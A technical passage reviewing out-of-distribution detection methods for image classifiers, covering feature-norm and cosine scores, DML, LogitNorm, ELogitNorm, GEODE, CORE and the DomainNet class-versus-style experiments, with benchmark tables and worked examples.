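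LogitGap did better than both alternatives in all of these tests. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC. The first four rows use CLIP, and the last uses an ordinary ResNet, for which MCM is the same as the softmax score:

| Known classes and OOD images | Largest logit | MCM | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, three sets of new classes | 77.5%, 77.0% | 78.8%, 77.2% | 75.2%, 79.2% |
| ImageNet-100, the same three sets | 46.7%, 90.1% | 49.9%, 90.4% | 44.2%, 91.4% |
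| ImageNet-10, with ImageNet-20 as OOD | 8.4%, 98.5% | 6.4%, 98.9% | 3.8%, 99.1% |
| ImageNet-20, with ImageNet-10 as OOD | 20.2%, 97.3% | 22.6%, 97.2% | 14.0%, 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, six sets | 48.2%, 89.9% | 37.2%, 89.8% | 34.9%, 90.6% |

ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 contain classes with similar meanings, such as dogs and wolves. With ten classes, the top 20% is two logits, so LogitGap measures only the difference between them.

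On ImageNet, MCM had a slightly higher FPR95 than the largest logit, which for CLIP ranks images in the same order as the largest cosine. Ming and colleagues had found a 26-point advantage for MCM with the same type of CLIP model but different OOD images. The benefit of applying softmax to cosines therefore depends on the OOD images.

LogitGap's improvement on ImageNet is modest. The adaptive version lowered FPR95 only to 74.9%, so it still accepted about three-quarters of the OOD images. GL-MCM, an extension of MCM that also uses features from parts of the image, had nearly the same FPR95, at 75.3%. Its AUROC was about 1.6 points lower than LogitGap's, based on the 77.6% average of its three individual results. The published average is 74.7%, which would make the gap 4.5 points, but it doesn't match those results.

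## What the length of the feature vector adds to its direction

A cosine score ignores the length of the feature vector, the feature norm. Three invented images show what this gains and loses. Suppose every class's weight vector has length 1, so the maximum logit is the feature norm times the largest cosine:

| Image | Feature norm | Largest cosine | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
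| B, unfamiliar | 15 | 0.6 | 9 |
| C, unfamiliar | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The maximum logit is the same for A and B, because B's extra length makes up for its poor alignment. The cosine separates A from B but is the same for A and C. The feature norm separates A from C but is largest for B, which makes B look the most familiar. A detector that used the cosine and the norm separately could reject B for its direction and C for its length.

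This only helps if real unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors, as C does. In an ordinary network, their vectors are only slightly shorter than those of familiar images, but changes to training can make the difference much larger.

### Splitting the maximum logit

In 2023, Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the two parts separately. They leave out the bias and treat all weight vectors as equally long, which is roughly true at the end of training. The maximum logit then splits into a sum:

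log(maximum logit) = log(largest cosine) + log(feature norm) + constant

Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so the maximum logit always gives the two parts equal weight on this scale. Zhang and Xiang's post-hoc detector, Decoupling MaxLogit (DML), makes the weight adjustable:

S(x) = λ × largest cosine + feature norm

Before adding the parts, they divide each by its total over ID data, so that the norm doesn't dominate just because its values are larger. Dividing by the averages gives the same ranking. If the ID averages are 0.8 for the cosine and 10 for the norm, the three images score as follows:

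| Image | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 2.13 | 4.38 |
| B, unfamiliar | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| C, unfamiliar | 1.53 | 3.78 |

With λ = 3, a single threshold accepts A and rejects the other two. At λ = 0, the score is the feature norm alone. As λ grows, the ranking of inputs by score approaches their ranking by cosine.

Zhang and Xiang choose λ by how well the detector rejects Gaussian noise, so they don't need real OOD images. But ODIN's settings for noise and for photographs are very different, which suggests that noise may be a poor guide to photographs.

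On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine had an average AUROC of 81.8% over six OOD sets, while the feature norm had 56.9%, not far above chance. The maximum logit, which multiplies the cosine by the norm, reached 81.0%, slightly worse than the cosine alone. DML reached 82.3%.

DML's small gain disappears at the strict threshold, where its FPR95 was 74.0% against 73.1% for the maximum logit. This is due to one OOD set, cropped LSUN, where DML raised FPR95 from 42.5% to 60.3%. On the other five sets, it lowered the average from 79.2% to 76.7%. Length was probably the more useful part on cropped LSUN, so a single λ can't suit both that set and the others. GradNorm, which also depends on the size of the feature vector, had an AUROC of 90.7% on cropped LSUN but only 52.8% on average.

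DML helped more on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where it reduced FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7% and raised AUROC from 86.6% to 87.3%. GradNorm did better still, with an FPR95 of 40.7% and an AUROC of 87.6%.

### Why length is more informative when the loss ignores it

Zhang and Xiang then replaced the ordinary final layer with a cosine classifier, which uses a fixed scale of 40 and leaves the feature norm out of its logits. The AUROC of the feature norm rose from 56.9% to 76.4%, and that of the cosine from 81.8% to 84.1%.

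Their explanation is that ordinary training lets a network reduce its loss on an easy image by lengthening the feature vector, which makes an already correct prediction more confident. The network can therefore lower the total loss without improving its features for hard images. A cosine classifier prevents this because the vector's length doesn't affect the loss.

This explains why the features improve, but not why their length should indicate familiarity. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) offer a fuller account in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*. During training, they rescale each feature vector to length 1 before the final layer. At test time, they skip the rescaling and use the original length as the score.

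With rescaled features, the loss depends only on the direction of z, so its gradient g is at right angles to z. A gradient step of size η then makes the vector longer, by Pythagoras's theorem:

‖z − ηg‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

For example, a step of 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 increases its length to about 10.05. Because of the rescaling, this growth doesn't affect the loss, so nothing in the loss reverses it. Haas and colleagues suggest that patterns shared by many training images receive the most updates, so images that contain these patterns end up with long feature vectors. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so its vector stays short.

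Ordinary training reduces these differences in length. Late in training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their class average, and the class averages become equally long and evenly spread in angle. Features that minimize the usual loss also show this pattern, called neural collapse. Haas and colleagues suspect that networks achieve equal lengths by producing similar lengths for any input. In their ordinary ResNet-18, the average feature norm was almost the same for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and noise. After training with rescaled features, the CIFAR-10 images had much longer vectors than the other inputs.

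The effect on detection was large. These are AUROC figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the feature norm as the only score:

| Network | OOD set | Ordinary training | Rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SVHN | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 85.8% | 98.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 90.4% |

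The ordinary networks were trained for 350 epochs and the others for 60 or 100. Classification accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.6% on the ResNet-18 and rose slightly on the ResNet-50.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Gradient descent changes the network's weights and moves the feature vectors only indirectly, so the formula makes the mechanism plausible but does not prove it. To check it, Haas and colleagues grouped training images by their final feature norm and found that the longest vectors had changed most from epoch to epoch. But they measured change as a squared distance, which is naturally larger for long vectors. They leave a causal test to future work.

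### Center loss and focal loss

Changing the loss function can shift information between the feature vector's direction and its length. Zhang and Xiang compared the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, with two alternatives.

Center loss adds a penalty for the squared distance between each feature vector and the average μ of its class:

loss = −log p + ω‖z − μ‖²

The penalty pulls the features of a class together, which also makes their lengths similar. On CIFAR, Zhang and Xiang left it out for the first 60 of 200 epochs, then set its weight ω to 0.001 and later to 0.005.

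Focal loss reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies confidently:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, the setting used here, focal loss reduces the loss to 1% of its usual value for an image with p = 0.9 and to 25% for one with p = 0.5. The harder image's loss is normally about 7 times the easier image's, and under focal loss it is about 164 times.

To explain the results, Zhang and Xiang define two measures on the training images. Within-class feature convergence (WFC) compares the spread of features inside each class with the spread of the class averages, and is low when the classes are compact. Class-mean feature convergence (CFC) measures how far each class's average feature is from its weight vector, after rescaling both, and is low when they agree. The table combines these measures with Zhang and Xiang's AUROC figures for six CIFAR-100 networks:

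| Classifier and loss | WFC | Feature norm | CFC | Cosine | Maximum logit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 3,778 | 56.9% | 0.79 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary, center | 2,106 | 64.9% | 0.69 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary, focal | 4,115 | 43.9% | 0.75 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 396 | 76.4% | 0.62 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Cosine, center | 251 | 89.9% | 1.17 | 77.4% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
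| Cosine, focal | 554 | 69.9% | 0.47 | 90.9% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

Whether the feature norm or the cosine is the better score depends on the training loss. With a cosine classifier, the norm was better by 12 points under center loss, while the cosine was better by 21 points under focal loss.

Zhang and Xiang conclude that compact classes improve detection with the norm, and that agreement between class averages and weights improves detection with the cosine. The first claim fits all six networks, since the norm's AUROC falls steadily as WFC rises. The second fits the cosine classifiers but not the ordinary ones, where the network with the lowest CFC had the worst cosine score. Both measures use only training images, so they can't explain why unfamiliar images have short feature vectors.

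The last row also shows a weakness in tuning λ on noise. DML reached an AUROC of only 89.4%, though a large enough λ would have given it the cosine's 90.9%. Length can help even when it is worse than guessing on its own, as it was in the ordinary network with focal loss, where adding the norm to the cosine raised AUROC from 81.5% to 83.1%.

### Combining two specialized networks

Zhang and Xiang's strongest detector, DML+, uses two cosine classifiers, one trained with focal loss and the other with center loss. It adds the cosine from the first to the norm from the second, with λ = 1. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUROC of 91.6% and an FPR95 of 37.8%. On ImageNet it reached 93.2% and 29.8%, though the norm alone was almost as good, at 92.4% and 30.5%.

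Part of any such gain could come from using two networks. To check this, Zhang and Xiang averaged the logits of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and used the maximum as the score, which gave an AUROC of 91.6% over eight OOD sets. Each network alone had about 89%, and DML+ had 97.1%, so most of the improvement came from the training.

The improvement didn't extend to the OOD images most similar to the training images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, DML+ had an AUROC of 76.7%, compared with 76.9% for the maximum logit of an ordinary network.

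### LogitNorm: training without the length of the logits

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, address the same shortcut one step later in the network. Their method, LogitNorm, removes the length of the logit vector, rather than the feature vector, from the loss.

Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss even after the network classifies an image correctly. If the logits are 3, 1 and 1 and the first class is correct, its probability is 78.7% and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 96.5% and cuts the loss to 0.04, although the prediction is the same. Wei and colleagues found that the average length of the logit vector kept growing during training for both ID and OOD images.

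LogitNorm divides the logits f by their length ‖f‖ and a small constant τ before applying softmax:

loss = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / (τ‖f‖))]

Here f_y is the logit of the correct class. The logits (3, 1, 1) and (6, 2, 2) now give the same loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector.

The constant τ has to be small because the scaled logits always have length 1/τ, which limits how confident the network can be. A cosine classifier needs a large scale for the same reason. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, after tuning it on Gaussian noise.

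At test time, the detector applies the ordinary softmax to the original logits, so their length counts again. These are the average lengths for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, and the detection results averaged over six OOD sets:

| Training loss | Logit length, ID | Logit length, OOD | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
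| Cross-entropy with a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 96.9% | 15.7% |

The middle row shows that small logits alone don't help detection. A penalty on length shortens the logits of all images, while LogitNorm leaves ID images with logits three times as long as those of OOD images. As with rescaled features, length became a useful signal once the loss stopped depending on it. Wei and colleagues don't explain why OOD images get shorter logits, but Haas and colleagues' argument about growing vectors would apply here.

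On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm reduced FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%. The gain again varied with the OOD set. FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% for cropped LSUN, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% for the scenes in Places365.

The short logits make the raw probabilities far too underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 for cross-entropy. A calibration temperature reduces the gap to 0.4 points, slightly better than cross-entropy with the same correction. Other scores may also need adjusting. For the energy score, Wei and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

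### Feature collapse and ELogitNorm

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found two side effects of LogitNorm. One is what they call dimensional collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, the features varied in only a few directions and hardly at all in the others, which discards information that feature-based scores could have used.

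They call the second effect origin collapse, in which OOD features gather near the zero vector. This happens with cross-entropy too, but they argue that LogitNorm encourages it. The length of the logit vector, ‖f‖, is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so dividing by ‖f‖ is much like dividing by the distance between the feature z and the origin.

Their proof of this proportionality has a gap. It includes a lower bound on the logit norm ‖f‖ that grows with the feature norm ‖z‖, but if a feature vector is at right angles to every weight vector, its logits equal the biases, however long it is. The proportionality therefore depends on the direction of the features relative to the weight vectors. Ding and colleagues did observe it in trained networks.

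Origin collapse isn't obviously a fault, since a norm score detects short feature vectors. The objection is that distance from the origin is a poor substitute for certainty. In the invented cat-dog classifier with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), the features (3, 1) and (6, 4) have lengths of 3.16 and 7.21, but both are 1.41 from the decision boundary, the line where the two logits are equal.

Their remedy, ELogitNorm, therefore divides the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries:

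D(z) = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ |(w_c − wᵢ)·z + b_c − bᵢ| / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖

where c is the predicted class, N is the number of classes and the sum runs over the other classes. The loss is cross-entropy on f/D(z), with no τ to tune.

The numerator of each fraction is the gap between the largest logit and another logit. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, D(z) is proportional to the average gap, the same quantity that ranks images in ODIN at very high temperatures. ELogitNorm removes the size of this average gap from the training loss, much as LogitNorm removes the length of the logit vector.

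Ding and colleagues argue that this keeps the features from collapsing to a single point. The feature norm is zero only at the origin, whereas D(z) is zero wherever the predicted class ties with all the others. With 512 features and ten classes, those points form a space of 503 dimensions. They assume without proof that training pushes features toward points where the divisor is small, but the measured features did vary in more directions than with LogitNorm.

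These are AUROC figures for the softmax score under the three training losses:

| Training set and OOD group | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near-OOD | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
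| ImageNet, 200 classes, far-OOD | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improved far-OOD detection on every training set. LogitNorm made near-OOD detection worse on every training set except CIFAR-10. ELogitNorm reversed much of that decline and slightly outperformed cross-entropy on the full ImageNet, but it still did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet.

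ELogitNorm also works with more scores. SCALE, a post-hoc method that rescales the features before computing the logits, had a far-OOD AUROC of 86.5% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 96.9% on one trained with ELogitNorm. But on CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm changed the nearest-neighbor score by less than half a point on both OOD groups.

Classification accuracy depended on the number of training epochs. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, it was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm. After 100 epochs, ELogitNorm was about half a percentage point behind cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets.

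### Keeping an adjustable part of the length

The designer of a post-hoc detector can also choose how much of the length to keep. Both length and direction affect the Mahalanobis detector, and if lengths vary widely, they can dominate its estimate of the features' spread. Rescaling every vector to length 1 prevents this but discards any information in the lengths.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use a scaling with a continuous setting β:

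φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

The direction stays the same and the new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). For two vectors of lengths 4 and 16, this gives:

| β | New lengths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 and 256 | Exaggerates the difference |
| 0 | 4 and 16 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | Keeps part of the difference |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Removes length |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.06 | Reverses the order |

After scaling the features, the detector estimates the class averages and the spread again.

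Janiak and colleagues choose β from ID images alone. For each β between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.25, they compute

P(β) = m(β) × |s(β)|

Here m estimates how many directions the features spread in around a typical point, and s measures how quickly the spread within classes shrinks from the widest direction to the narrowest. They select the most pronounced turning point of P between the ends of the range. This is a maximum for some networks and a minimum for others, so the rule is more empirical than principled. It is based on their finding that m × |s|, measured on unscaled features, tracks the detector's error rate across networks.

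They tested the method on twelve vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ID set was ImageNet and the results are FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets:

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Selected β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
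| Average of all twelve | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

On average, the rule improved on removing length completely by only 0.7 points. Removing length made the first network three points worse and the CLIP network almost six points better, so no single amount of length is right for every network. The rule came close to the better of keeping or removing length for the first network and improved on both for the second, but it gave a poor amount for the third.

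### GEODE: a target length that depends on the angle

A training method can explicitly encourage unfamiliar images to have short feature vectors. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) does this with artificial features instead of outlier images. It shuffles each entry of the feature vector independently across the images in a training batch. The resulting vectors combine realistic individual values in ways that match no real image.

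GEODE then gives each artificial vector a target length:

t = s² × α × r

where s is the largest cosine between the vector and any class average, r is the average length of ID features, and α is normally 0.2. The loss includes the squared difference between the vector's actual length and t. If r is 10, a vector pointing straight at a class average has a target of 2, one with s = 0.7 has a target of 0.98, and one with s = 0.1 has a target of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, a further term lengthens ID features that are shorter than r.

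Making the target depend on angle is a compromise between the softmax score and the nearest-neighbor score. Shrinking every artificial vector to zero helps the softmax score by making logits small, but it erases differences that the nearest-neighbor score relies on. Abrahao reports that a target of zero raised the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points and lowered the nearest-neighbor score's by 0.3. The angle-dependent target, without the extra term for ID features, raised the softmax score's AUROC by 1.4 points and the nearest-neighbor score's by 0.5.

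It is surprising that the angle matters this much, because the target is practically zero for most of the shuffled vectors anyway. In an ordinary network, their average s was only 0.096, which gives a target of about 0.2% of the ID length. The difference may come from the few vectors that land near a class average, or from changes in the features during training.

These are near-OOD AUROC figures for GEODE and ordinary training:

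| Training set and score | Ordinary training | GEODE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax score | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, energy score | 87.6% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbor | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, softmax score | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100, energy score | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, softmax score | 83.3% | 82.3% |

GEODE clearly helps logit-based scores on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where both networks trained for 400 epochs, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. On the 200-class ImageNet, GEODE did worse despite training for more than twice as many epochs. Abrahao attributes this to neural collapse being weaker with many classes, because GEODE's theory assumes compact, evenly spaced classes.

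A separate version combines GEODE with Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on real outlier images. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure alone had an AUROC of 94.9% with the softmax score and 88.9% with the nearest-neighbor score. Adding GEODE barely changed the softmax AUROC but raised the nearest-neighbor AUROC to 94.8%.

GEODE also failed to improve a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Transformers often normalize the features just before the final layer, which makes their lengths nearly constant, so a method based on length has little variation to use.

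### CORE: separating the part that produces the logit

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, divide the feature vector itself into two parts. One part lies along the weight vector w of the predicted class, and the other, the residual, is at right angles to it:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

Applied to the three images at the start, the split shows what the maximum logit leaves out:

| Image | Length of z∥ | Length of z⊥ | Maximum logit |
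|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 9 | 4.4 | 9 |
| B, unfamiliar | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| C, unfamiliar | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

A and B have the same z∥, and the difference between them is entirely in the residual. CORE doesn't use the residual's length, however, only its direction. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of familiar images in the same class tend to point the same way, while those of unfamiliar images align with that direction less. The method averages the residuals of some training images in each class, about 13 per class for ImageNet, to get a typical direction μ⊥. Its score is

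S(x) = [E(x) − m_E] / σ_E + [cos(z⊥, μ⊥) − m_R] / σ_R

where E is the energy score, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each part over ID training images. Length therefore enters through the energy score, while the second part depends on direction alone.

The residual doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it can affect the other logits, and through them the energy score. Yang and colleagues' description of it as what the classifier discards is therefore true only of the predicted class's logit, and the two parts of CORE aren't fully independent. The measured correlation between them was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another. A very high energy score can also offset a poor residual score, so adding the two doesn't reject every image that fails on one of them, contrary to what the paper suggests.

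The two parts still complement each other well. These are average AUROC figures over eight OOD sets for each network, where Swin is another vision transformer:

| Network and training set | Energy score | Residual cosine | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
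| Swin, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

CORE had the highest average of the 17 detectors compared, followed at 83.6% by the Mahalanobis detector with features rescaled to length 1. CORE's advantage is its consistency. A detector that combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances did much better on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, at 87.7%, but fell to 71.2% on the ImageNet ViT.

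The residual helps less when the new classes closely resemble the old ones and may share their typical directions. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, CORE had a lower AUROC than the energy score alone on both near-OOD sets, at 77.4% against 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% against 80.3% on TinyImageNet. But with Swin on ImageNet, CORE raised AUROC from 79.1% to 83.1% on SSB-hard and from 84.4% to 90.9% on NINCO, two sets of new classes that OpenOOD counts as near-OOD.

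## Unfamiliar classes compared with unfamiliar styles

Most of the OOD sets in these experiments differ from the training images in both class and appearance. Hsu and colleagues separated the two changes with DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles. ODIN and Generalized ODIN detected new styles much better than the softmax score did, but they were no better at detecting new classes.

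### The DomainNet experiment

DomainNet has 345 classes. Hsu and colleagues used the four styles that had class labels at the time: photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings, which are rough line doodles. They split the classes by number into group A, with 173 classes, and group B, with the other 172, and trained ResNet-34 networks only on photographs of group A. This gives four combinations:

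| | Photographs | Other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Group A classes | In-distribution | Covariate shift |
| Group B classes | Semantic shift | Both shifts |

The photographs in both groups come from the same collection, so they should differ mainly in what they show. After cropping and resizing, the images are 224 by 224 pixels, much larger than CIFAR's.

The experiment compares the softmax score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and DeConf-C, the cosine form of Generalized ODIN. As in their CIFAR tests, the last three use input perturbation without any tuning on OOD images. These are the AUROC figures, averaged over three training runs:

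| OOD images | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Infographics, known classes | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Infographics, new classes | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
| Quick drawings, known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
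| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |
| Uniform noise | 54.7% | 75.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The softmax score beat both ODIN and DeConf-C by about five points on photographs of new classes. In the other three styles, both methods beat the softmax score by 3 to 18 points, whether the classes were known or new.

Averaging the results hides this difference. Over the seven sets of real images, DeConf-C averages 88.2% and the softmax score averages 79.1%. Hsu and colleagues write that DeConf-C "still performs the best", which is true of most rows but not of the row that tests only new classes.

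"Generalized ODIN" also concludes that new classes are the hardest to detect, new styles are easier, and images with both changes are the easiest. The relative difficulty depends partly on the detector, however. This order holds for ODIN and DeConf-C, but with the softmax score, photographs of new classes and sketches of known classes were almost equally hard to detect, at 75.1% and 75.5%.

The sketches make it possible to separate the effect of style from the effect of class. Replacing photographs of new classes with sketches of new classes raised the softmax score's AUROC by 6.7 points, ODIN's by 15.8 and DeConf-C's by 19.3. Replacing sketches of known classes with sketches of new classes raised AUROC by 6.3, 5.0 and 4.6 points, respectively. ODIN and DeConf-C are much more sensitive to style than the softmax score is, but no more sensitive to class.

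The Mahalanobis detector performed close to chance on new classes and did worse than the softmax score on six of the seven image sets. Yet it was the best detector of noise, so performance on noise was a poor predictor of performance on images here.

### New classes at the 95% threshold

ODIN's disadvantage on new classes disappears at the strict threshold. These are the TNR@TPR95 figures, the share of OOD images that each detector rejects:

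| OOD images | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| Sketches, known classes | 20.1% | 31.2% | 7.3% | 37.5% |
| Infographics, known classes | 23.5% | 27.8% | 21.6% | 45.4% |
| Quick drawings, known classes | 21.1% | 79.9% | 3.4% | 83.1% |

On new classes, ODIN ties with the softmax score in TNR@TPR95, and DeConf-C is 1.3 points behind. TNR@TPR95 is the share of OOD images that score below 95% of ID images, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. ODIN's lower AUROC must therefore come from OOD images that all these detectors would accept at the TPR95 threshold.

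The safest conclusion is that ODIN and DeConf-C didn't improve the detection of new classes. Whether they made it worse depends on the measure. All four detectors accepted at least 84% of the photographs of new classes, compared with 95% for guessing, so none would be much use for catching them at this threshold.

The improvement on styles holds under both measures. DeConf-C rejected 83.1% of the quick drawings of known classes, about six times the share of new-class photographs it rejected.

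### Why new classes might not benefit

The effect of temperature offers a possible explanation. A high temperature stops penalizing an image for having a strong second class. This helps familiar images that resemble two known classes, but it may also help unfamiliar ones. Suppose a classifier knows horses, cows and trucks, and receives these three images:

| Image | Logits | Softmax score, T = 1 | Maximum minus mean logit |
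|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 10, 7, 1 | 0.952 | 4.00 |
| Photograph of a zebra | 12, 11, 0 | 0.731 | 4.33 |
| Quick drawing of a horse | 5, 1, 1 | 0.965 | 2.67 |

The invented zebra has many animal features but doesn't clearly match either animal class. Its ordinary softmax score is low because its horse and cow logits are close. At a very high temperature, where images rank by the maximum minus the mean logit, the zebra scores as more familiar than the horse. The drawing has little detail, so all its logits are small and it scores low at high temperature, but one logit still stands out enough to give it a high ordinary softmax score.

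DeConf-C could make the same mistake with the zebra, because the largest cosine also doesn't depend on how close the second class is. Hsu and colleagues don't report the logits or cosines needed to test this explanation.

The perturbation may be another cause, because Hsu and colleagues' rule for choosing ε can't set it to zero. ODIN slightly improved AUROC on Liang and colleagues' held-out CIFAR-100 classes, where the tuned ε was very small.

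### How far one experiment can be trusted

For this comparison, Hsu and colleagues used one dataset (DomainNet), one network design and one split of the classes. Splitting classes by number doesn't control how closely the new classes resemble the old ones, so another split could give a different result. The table also has no standard deviations, which makes small differences hard to judge.

The classifier labeled only 73.6% of the familiar photographs correctly, and the DeConf-C version labeled 72.2%. A network that often confuses the classes it was trained on may also be poor at recognizing new ones.

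New classes from the same collection aren't always as hard to detect as the 75.1% on DomainNet suggests. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 19 types of satellite image and used other types from the same collection as OOD. The classifier was 99.8% accurate, and its softmax score reached an AUROC of 94.9%. The same test on photographs of textures, where accuracy was 79.5%, gave an AUROC of only 71.5%. Two datasets are too few to show that accuracy caused the difference.

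### The same methods on OpenOOD v1.5

The OpenOOD benchmark allows a broader comparison. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, was still the latest release of *OpenOOD* in June 2026. These AUROC figures come from the journal paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues:

| Training set and OOD group | Softmax score | ODIN | Generalized ODIN | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 82.9% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
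| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 79.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 79.3% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near-OOD | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far-OOD | 90.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.0% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 91.5% |

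On CIFAR-100 and both versions of ImageNet, all three methods did worse than the softmax score on near-OOD images and better on far-OOD images. This resembles the DomainNet result, although some differences are small. On CIFAR-100, for example, ODIN was 0.4 points below the softmax score on near-OOD images.

The exception is CIFAR-10, where Generalized ODIN and LogitNorm did better than the softmax score on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, while ODIN did worse on both. All three methods still compared more favorably with the softmax score on far-OOD images. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are all animals or vehicles, so many objects in the near-OOD sets, such as bottles and apples, resemble none of them. When a classifier has 100 or 1,000 classes, an unfamiliar object is more likely to resemble one of them, which may be why the near-OOD gains disappeared on the larger datasets.

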